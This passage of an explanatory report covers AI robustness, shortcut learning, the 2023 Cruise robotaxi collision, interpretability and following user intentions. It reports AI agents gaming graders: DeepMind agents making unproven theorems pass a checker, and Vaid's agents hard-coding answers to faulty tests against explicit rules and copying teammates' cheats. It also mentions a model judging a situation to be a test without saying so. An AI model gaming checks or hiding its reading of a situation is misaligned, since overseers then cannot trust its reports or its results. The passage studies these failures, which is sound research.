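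Probabilistic robustness requires the behaviour to be likely among nearby inputs, with closer inputs usually counting for more. Hornischer gives an example with two inputs, a and b, where the probability must exceed 2/3. The model shows the behaviour on a but not on b. Around a, the behaviour has a probability of 3/4, so it is robust there. Around b, it has a probability of 1/2, so neither the behaviour nor its absence is robust. This definition allows a boundary, but Countermodels fails again because the behaviour isn't robustly absent anywhere.

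The probabilistic definition allows exceptions. With a threshold of 0.7, the answer could differ for nearly 30% of nearby inputs, which leaves little protection against an attacker who is searching for them. Behaviours that are robust individually may also not be robust in combination. If five independent behaviours each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all five occur together is only 0.77. Hornischer still considers the probabilistic definition a promising start, between a uniform definition that is too strong and an input-dependent one that is too weak.

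Engineers can also let the classifier give no answer for some inputs. The networks that Leino and colleagues build give no classification in a band at least ε wide between categories. On the path from 2 to 3, such a network would answer 2, then give no answer, then answer 3. A small change can still move an image from 2 into the band, so classifying an image as a 2 isn't robust in Hornischer's sense, but a small change can't move the image directly from 2 to 3. That is good enough for many purposes, though it leaves some images unclassified. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks gave a correct and provably robust answer for 63% of images at a large value of ε. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) takes a related approach, requiring robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

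### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too stable. A classifier that labels every image a 2 is perfectly robust but useless, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Excessive invariance is a less obvious version of this fault, in which a model ignores some changes to what a picture shows.

One of their examples is a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Most small alterations disappear at this step, which makes the classifier very robust. But the step can make an image that people read as a 4 identical to one they read as a 1.

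Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already found an extreme case in a network not trained for robustness. They designed the network so that it could also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined one photograph's scores for 1,000 categories with the information that the network had not used to classify another photograph. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first. On ordinary photographs, the network was about as accurate as several standard networks of the time.

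In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) investigated whether robustness training makes this fault worse. They altered MNIST digits to look like different digits, changing each pixel by at most a set fraction of the range from black to white. Forty people classified the altered images. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 images when the limit was 0.3, and for 37 of 100 when it was 0.4.

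The table compares models at the limit of 0.3. An ordinary attack tries to change the model's answer while leaving the digit recognisable. The last column covers only alterations that changed people's answer.

| Model | Still correct under ordinary attack | Agrees with people when the digit changes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS, which uses black-and-white pixels | 77% | 0% |
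| Trained on adversarial images | 92% | 0% |

The percentages in the last column rest on few images, but the same pattern appeared with larger alterations and with other robust models.

The problem occurred even in a model with a mathematical proof of robustness. Another group had certified that the model would keep the correct label for 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations at that limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 alterations that one of the researchers made by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, which is close to chance for ten digits. The proof was correct, but it only showed that the model's answer would stay the same. Counting that answer as correct depended on the assumption that the right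 answer would not change either.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such models can score well through shortcut learning, because tidy datasets contain stable, predictive clues that don't define the category. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8. Models that also trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

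A change of 0.4 per pixel is large, so one remedy is to certify only smaller changes. A permitted change would then be less likely to alter the digit, but the guarantee would cover fewer changes. This may not prevent excessive invariance either, because even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more prone to it than the undefended model.

Later research suggests that better training can ease the trade-off. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network became relatively robust to both kinds of altered images, those that should change its answer and those that shouldn't, when it was trained on them simultaneously. The researchers used human labels because they found that an earlier algorithm for generating such images mislabeled them.

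Even a small limit on how much an attack can alter an image may allow changes that make the original label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and allowed each pixel value to change by only about 3% of its range. Their best model was correct on 74% of images under attack, and they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. A model that responds sensibly to one of these images can be marked wrong. The researchers therefore want attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels.

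### Similarity depends on meaning

To apply that rule, someone has to decide which alterations preserve what an image shows. Pixel distance is a poor guide. Tramèr and colleagues made two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, both equally large by a common measure of distance. One added noise that people could barely see, if at all, and the other replaced the bird with a pineapple.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as the classification task. Suppose a measure always places an image of a digit closer to every image of the same digit than to any image of a different one. Anyone with this measure could classify digits perfectly by keeping one example of each and choosing the nearest. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between images of the same digit and 1 between images of different digits.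 Engineers therefore can't fully define similarity before they have solved the classification task.

Partial answers about which inputs should count as similar are still useful. We know that a slight rotation doesn't turn a 2 into a 3, and that a new X-ray machine doesn't change a patient's illness. But each of these is a judgement about the task. Fairness requires the same kind of judgement, because the data about people doesn't determine which differences between them matter. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines fairness in much the same way as global robustness, requiring that a network's decisions not depend on sensitive attributes such as age or gender. Two loan applicants who differ only in gender should therefore count as similar, while two who differ only in income perhaps should not.

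For the maintenance assistant, "open the valve" and "close the valve" differ by one word, and two revisions of a procedure may differ by one digit in the header. The assistant's owners could test it on pairs of requests that should receive the same procedure, and on pairs that look almost alike but should receive different ones. The usual robustness tests leave out the second kind. Whoever writes either kind has to know the work well enough to say which differences matter.

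## Interpreting the environment correctly

A robust classifier gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, but that answer also has to be correct. "Correct interpretation" can mean at least four things, and a system can achieve one without the others. The table illustrates these with a driverless car whose camera software reports a stop sign.

| What has to be correct | What that means for the car | How it can go wrong |
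|---|---|---|
| Truth | There is a stop sign ahead | The software has reported a red advertisement |
| Features | The report depends on the sign itself | The software responds to junctions, where signs usually stand |
| Reference | The label "stop sign" is about stop signs | The label is really about red octagons of any kind |
| Situation | The car's conclusion about what is going on is right | The sign is real, but it is on a lorry that is taking it to a building site |

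Semantic correctness, as defined earlier, requires a system's interpretation of its situation to match the actual situation. For a car in traffic, the conclusion matters most because the car acts on it. The other three matter partly as evidence that a correct conclusion wasn't luck.

### Whether the output is true

Truth is the easiest to test, provided someone knows the right answer. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure consistency, but its results also show how well models read pictures. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

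Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image. The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got every attempt right in 86% of the question families.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models they were testing, label the cause of each error. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84% of the time and put the share of perception errors at 72%, so the overall result probably doesn't depend on which model labels the errors.

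Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical and algorithmic families in which it got every attempt right from 55.1% to 97.5%. For visual families, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A likely explanation is that a model can use extra reasoning to recheck a sum, but not to recover a detail it never extracted from the picture.

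Visual perception is improving quickly, though. GPT-6 Astra got every attempt right in 73.9% of visual families, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 90.2%.

People had the opposite pattern of difficulty. They were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%), whereas the models averaged 83% and 98% respectively. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The difference is still encouraging for human oversight, because reviewers are most useful when they don't share the machine's weaknesses. A person with time to look at the same picture may well catch a miscount.

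### Whether it depends on the right features

A classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train one on 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 photographs of camels, 950 of them on sand. If it learns the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel", it will be right on 95% of these photographs but mislabel every cow on a beach. Testing it on photographs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because it will score about 95% on those too.

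Geirhos and colleagues gave a general account of this fault in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. Their examples included cows in unexpected places and a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. The system had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

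The background of a photograph can be useful evidence. If a photograph shows a blurred brown shape in a pasture, the pasture is a good reason to think the shape is a cow, and people use such evidence too. The mistake is to let the background outweigh a clear view of the animal. How much weight the background should get depends on the task, so engineers have to specify which features are the right ones to use.

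The leading models of 2026 would presumably recognise a cow on a beach, but they still take some shortcuts. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had changed. The familiar wording plays the same role as the grass, since it usually goes with the textbook answer. These errors made up less than 1% of all attempts, on questions chosen because models found them hard.

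### What makes something a stop-sign detector

Calling an answer wrong assumes that we know what it is about. Cappelen and Dever (2021) question that assumption in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, trained on photographs sorted into those with stop signs and those without. A light blinks when the network responds to a photograph. The example raises the question of what makes the network a detector of stop signs in particular.

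The training shows only that the network responds to some structural property of the pixels, S, that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be too complicated for anyone to understand, and it may not coincide with stop signs in new photographs. A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can be enough to make its photograph lack S. If the network is an S detector, it hasn't made a mistake when the light fails to blink at the taped sign, because the photograph doesn't have S.

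Cappelen and Dever answer that facts outside the network determine what its outputs are about. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. The score measures creditworthiness because developers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, not because of anything in the network's calculations. With different training data, the same network could have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

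This answer adapts externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. It also bears on the symbol grounding problem, which *Trust in Language Grounding* (Bossens and Evers, 2022) traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In 1990 Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own instead of one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Externalists can reply that human words also get part of their meaning from outside the speaker's head.

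The main objection is that engineers don't need a theory of reference. If StopSignDetector is reliable, its blinking is evidence of a stop sign, much as a falling barometer is evidence of bad weather, and nobody has to decide what the blinking is about. Cappelen and Dever call this the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view.

They reply that it takes reliability for granted. We know that S causes the blinking, but the training gives us no reason to expect S to occur with stop signs in new photographs. They suspect that a satisfactory theory of reliability would come close to being a theory of content as well.

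This reply seems too strong. Light from the signs produced the patterns in the photographs, so the link between S and stop signs isn't a coincidence. If developers test the network on a large random sample of photographs from the roads where it will operate, a good score is a reason to rely on it there, whatever S is. The reply is more persuasive for conditions outside the sample, such as snow or tape on the signs.

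Externalism also gives little assurance that a system performs well. On this view, a badly trained network can still represent stop signs, which is why its failures to recognize them count as errors.

Suppose the maintenance library still marks a procedure as "current" after the manufacturer has withdrawn and replaced it. If "current" means the newest version in the library, the label is correct. If it means the version in force, the label became false when the manufacturer withdrew the procedure. The software may treat the two meanings identically, so the people who run the library have to decide which one the label refers to.

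### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies, and its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, concentrates on what Cruise told the authorities. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from both firms' findings.

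The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | Response of the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | She is crossing the car's lane | Predicts that she will be out of the way in time; the car keeps accelerating |
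| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, but doesn't consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Stops tracking her about a second later, then picks her up only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | Doesn't brake, though braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Commands braking and steering because the space is occupied |
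| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | The car has been dragging her | Enters a degraded mode because a wheel is slipping |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

One of the car's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her, and another showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her feet and legs but did not classify or track them. The lidar, which measures distances with lasers, was less useful because the car's body blocked much of its view of her just before the impact. The collision software relied on tracking data from those moments, which contributed to its error in locating her.

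The car moved because its designers wanted it to leave traffic after some kinds of collision. It was trying to reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", although this isn't necessarily the least risky option. Pulling over might have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but not with a person under the car. A mapping error also contributed. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

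Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the accident. But Cruise had already recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 for a defect. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the collision-detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should stay still. The two descriptions are compatible if the software did what its designers specified and the specification was wrong for this situation.

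Sources agree less about whether the car should have predicted the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted it. Koopman is more critical, and notes that Exponent also listed as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter its lane. A person stranded in traffic, and then a Nissan braking hard beside the car, were both signs of danger.

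The car got two things right without understanding the situation. It braked for an unidentified obstacle on the assumption that it might be a person. It later stopped because of wheel slip, when it might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Both safeguards were useful, but the second acted only after several seconds of dragging, because the software could not detect the mistake until it affected the car's movement.

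### Why perception is hard for autonomous systems

In a 2023 lecture, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis compared the information different machines need about their surroundings. A thermostat needs one number, the temperature. A chess robot needs a static image of the board. A self-driving car needs a constantly changing picture of the obstacles on the road. In *AI*, Sifakis (2023) distinguishes three sources of difficulty for such systems.

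Perception is complex because the system must turn ambiguous or vague signals into a model of the environment in time to act. The Cruise software had a fraction of a second to combine partial detections of a person, an occupied space and a jolt. Uncertainty adds complexity through incomplete information and unpredictable events, such as another driver hitting someone. Decisions are complex because there are many goals and many possible plans. After a collision, clearing the road and staying still are both sensible goals, but the car couldn't do both.

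A wrong model of the environment can make a bad plan look good, and better planning software won't correct the model. The Cruise car stopped within two seconds after the impact, so a record that a pedestrian had just disappeared nearby might have helped more than faster braking.

### Hazards with no fault present

The Cruise collision is the kind of problem that Safety of the Intended Functionality, the car industry standard that Al-Refai and colleagues draw on, is meant to prevent. Its number is ISO 21448, and it complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification is inadequate or that the system can't perform well enough, and it also covers foreseeable misuse. Its analysis runs roughly as follows, with the Cruise collision as an illustration:

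1. Engineers describe the intended function, its limits and the conditions of use. Here, the function is pulling over after a collision.
2. They ask what harm the function could do while working as designed, and how serious that harm would be. The car could drag someone.
3. They look for insufficiencies and for the "triggering conditions" that expose them. A person low on the ground, close to the bumper, may be hidden from the lidar.
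4. They change the function or restrict its use. The car could stay still after any collision in which a pedestrian may have been involved, until a remote operator has checked.
5. They test the scenarios they know about, then search for ones they don't, using simulation, varied test cases and road trials.
6. They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria set in advance. After release, they watch for new triggering conditions.

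The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The aim is to find unknown hazardous scenarios, make known ones safe, and keep the remaining risk acceptably low.

This suits the Cruise collision better than an analysis that starts from broken components, because the collision could happen without any component breaking. But it depends on people thinking of the right scenarios. Koopman notes that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", so they might have left that scenario out. Road trials are a slow way to find missing scenarios. If a hazardous scenario occurs at random once in ten million miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in a million miles of trials is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

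### Testing interpretation by changing the scene

Engineers can test how a system interprets a picture by making some changes that should alter its answer and others that shouldn't, as with the paired requests for the maintenance assistant. For the question "Is there a cow in this picture?", removing the cow should change the answer from yes to no, while moving the cow from grass to sand should leave it at yes. The table shows how four imaginary classifiers would do.

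| Classifier | Cow moved to sand | Cow removed, grass left |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to cows | Yes (right) | No (right) |
| Responds to grass | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Always answers yes | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) |
| Answers yes only to a cow on grass | No (wrong) | No (right) |

Engineers need to test with both kinds of change, since either kind alone would miss one of the faulty classifiers. The classifier that always answers yes is an extreme case of the excessive invariance that robustness training can produce. For the Cruise car, a simulation could replace the person with an empty cardboard box while keeping the collision the same, which might justify a different response. It could also change the person's clothes or the street lighting, neither of which should affect the response.

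*Humanity's First Exam* takes a similar approach, using families of four questions. Kelly and colleagues varied the names, clauses or picture layout within each family, which could change the right answer but not the task's logic. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed attempt had failures on only one question. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will interpret a similar question correctly, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability altogether.

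Sifakis points out that any such test needs an "oracle", someone or something that can decide whether the output is right. Traffic rules can be precise enough for software to do this, but a person has to judge whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Even with an oracle, passing tests shows only that nobody has found a counterexample yet.

Sifakis also holds that engineers cannot verify neural networks by reasoning about a mathematical model of them. This claim is too broad when applied to robustness, because some networks have been proved to keep the same outputs under small changes to the input. But proving that a car will recognise every person trapped under it would require a mathematical description of what such a person looks like to the sensors, and nobody has one.

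### Looking at internal states

Researchers can also look inside the network using interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. They examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. If they found an internal signal that responded to grass, and suppressing it made the answer "cow" disappear, they would have good evidence that the network was using grass as a shortcut.

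Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for translating activations into ordinary language. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release,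 it found cases in which the model appeared to interpret its situation correctly, as a test, but didn't say so in its output.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, so a description could in principle give the second model the information it needs while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

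A simpler approach uses a model's individual neurons as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a narrow question such as "Is this text harmful?", an ordinary classifier may be the better tool.

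Lindsey's December 2026 assessment of these tools is mixed. Translation into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it on models in use. The tools also help investigators work out why a model misbehaved. But they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's team has therefore shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

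Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this working hypothesis, earlier networks looked tangled largely because of ordinary design problems and weak tools. Even if it is right, understanding most neurons individually wouldn't immediately explain how they combine to produce a particular answer.

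For now, interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who expects interpretability to help show that a model has harmful aims but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". The same applies to shortcuts. Finding the grass signal would expose one, but researchers could miss it by looking in the wrong place.

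Cappelen and Dever raise a more basic doubt. If facts outside a network determine what its states are about, nobody can discover what they are about from the internal computations alone. But interpretability researchers rarely rely on those computations alone. Shone and Dunlap, for example, chose their neurons partly by looking at which passages activated them most strongly, which connects the neurons to something outside the network.

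## Acting on what people intend

A system with an accurate picture of its surroundings can still do something nobody wanted. Suppose the maintenance assistant can also send work orders and operate equipment. One night a supervisor types, "Clear the alarms on pump 4 before the morning shift." A leaking seal is setting off the alarms. The assistant could respond in at least four ways, depending on what it bases its actions on.

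| What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Switches off the alarms |
| The intention behind it | Has the crew tighten the seal tonight, so that the leak stops and the pump can run in the morning |
| The supervisor's interest | Has the crew replace the seal, because a tightened one would ruin the pump within a week, although the pump will then miss the morning shift |
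| The interests of others | Delays either repair until a tanker arrives, because the crew would otherwise drain oily water into a stream that the neighbours use |

The instruction is what the words literally ask for, and the intention is the result the supervisor had in mind. The supervisor's interest is whatever would serve them best, whether or not they realise it. Semantic correctness concerns the intention, so it rules out switching off the alarms, but it doesn't require the assistant to judge the supervisor's interests well or to look after the neighbours.

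The assistant can only estimate what is good for someone, and that person often has information it lacks. The supervisor may know, for example, that a new pump arrives on Thursday, in which case tightening the old seal is the sensible choice. The assistant would usually do better to spend a minute telling the supervisor that the seal won't last and asking what to do than to act on its own estimate of the supervisor's interest.

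People's intentions also don't cover every situation. The supervisor probably never thought about the stream, and so had no intention about it for the assistant to match. Perhaps they would have wanted the crew to wait if they had thought of it, but that is a prediction about the supervisor, and it may be false if the supervisor is careless.

### Whose intention counts

The company that runs the assistant may have told it never to switch off an alarm without an engineer's approval. If the supervisor then asks it to switch one off without that approval, the assistant can't act on both the company's intention and the supervisor's.

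OpenAI deals with such conflicts through a "chain of command" in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. The company's rule would therefore override the supervisor's request. The advantage of this ordering is that everyone who gives instructions can know in advance whose will prevail. The neighbours, who give no instructions, have to depend on OpenAI's safety boundaries and its requirement that models take account of foreseeable harm.

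A model could instead aim directly at the public good. OpenAI rejects this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) because it doesn't want models to pursue "benefiting humanity" on their own judgement. That seems wise, because people disagree a great deal about what benefits humanity, and a model that acted on its own answer would be hard to correct.

Suppose, though, that the supervisor wants the alarms off so that an inspector won't notice the leak. An assistant that recognises this aim and carries it out has interpreted its task correctly. The supervisor can justifiably rely on it to conceal leaks, but the inspector and the neighbours can't rely on it to reveal them. So when a system's work affects outsiders, acting faithfully on its user's intentions doesn't make it trustworthy to everyone.

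The more a system decides for itself, the more outsiders depend on there being things it won't do. A wrench makes no decisions, so nobody calls it untrustworthy for serving a burglar as well as a plumber. To refuse the right requests, a system also needs to read intentions correctly. An assistant that can't tell whether a user wants to hide a leak or silence a faulty alarm will either help with both or refuse both.

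### Specification gaming

Switching off the alarms is a simple case of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal wording of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the system exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Neither term implies that the system is malicious.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an example from mathematics. The agents had to prove theorems, and a program checked the proofs. One agent found a way to make unproven statements trivially true while leaving their text untouched, so the checker accepted its proofs. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

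Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such behaviour spreads by giving AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. For example, the test for a program that adds numbers might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat by adding a line that returned 5 for that input.

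The agents' instructions explicitly forbade this. The agents were not to change or bypass tests or treat test inputs as special cases, and they were to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design, sample size and predictions before each one. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

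When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid attributes the increase to a single sentence in the instructions for teams, under which the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included this sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when theirs did not.

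In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents saw what their own teammates had done, and some problems may have been easier for the whole team to cheat on. A later experiment is a fairer test because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

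| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another group found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

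### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may have acted as permission, or the teammate's code may have shown agents how to pass a test that correct code couldn't pass.

There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which fits the idea of permission. But most agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The 172 agents then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, and 59 of them still cheated.

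Another result suggests that some agents took the test as a sign of what the task's author wanted. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86% to 44%. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%, so this can't fully explain the copying.

Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The gap almost vanished (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

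Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when the cheat had not been approved. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

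Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work. The results still matter for reliability claims. The 7% rate was accurate for agents working alone, but it poorly predicted how the same model would behave once it could see its teammates' graded work. Adding a rule to the specification wouldn't have helped, because the rule was already there. The written rule and the automatic check set different standards for success, and most agents that saw a cheat pass the check followed the check.

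### Whether better specifications would help

Writing a better specification in response to specification gaming rules out one bad solution at a time, and nobody has a list of the ones that remain. The supervisor could have asked the assistant to clear the alarms by removing their cause, but the assistant might then shut down the pump, since a pump that isn't running doesn't leak. If the supervisor adds that the pump must be running by morning, the assistant might run it so slowly that the leak stays below the alarm threshold.

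Some engineers hope to do better with formal specifications, which state the rules in mathematical logic so precisely that software can check them. People still have to judge whether the rules capture what they want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. The researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used signal temporal logic, in which G means that something must hold throughout a period and F means that it must happen at some point during it. Here is a simplified specification for a robot playing capture the flag:

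G[0, 30](distance to opponents > 1) ∧ F[0, 30](robot is at the flag)

The formula requires the robot to stay more than one square away from its opponents for 30 time steps and to reach the flag at some point. Winning also requires bringing the flag home, so a robot that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the formula without winning.

In the experiment, a specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Each of the 62 participants judged in 30 cases whether the specification was valid, was impossible to satisfy, or allowed plans that lose. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, since half of the specifications were valid.

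The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot's team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without checking whether any permitted plan would lose. Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

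The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

The results don't show that experts can't check specifications, because the game was new to everyone and people who work with formal methods don't usually validate specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed another group's data on people who had studied or worked with a similar logic. Those people did better, but they had the easier task of deciding whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They too tended to have more trouble when the right answer was no. The stronger criticism is that the field has assumed people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed this, and none had tested it on anyone but its authors.

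The bias towards approval is the most worrying result for specification gaming, because a loophole is something that a specification permits but its author didn't want, and people missed those cases. Formal methods can help by having software search for a plan that obeys the rules and still loses. A person who watches the robot stand at the flag will see the problem at once. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs alongside the specification and asking them to choose the valid specification from several.

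Specifications in ordinary language also need help from people. OpenAI has used a model to grade whether responses comply with its Model Spec. OpenAI found that grading became more accurate when each test prompt came with a short rubric that a person had written or checked, although in theory the Spec alone is enough. In one rubric, the ideal response is a single haiku with nothing else. The rubrics also let OpenAI see where its models already interpret the Spec as intended without such help.

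### Instructions as evidence

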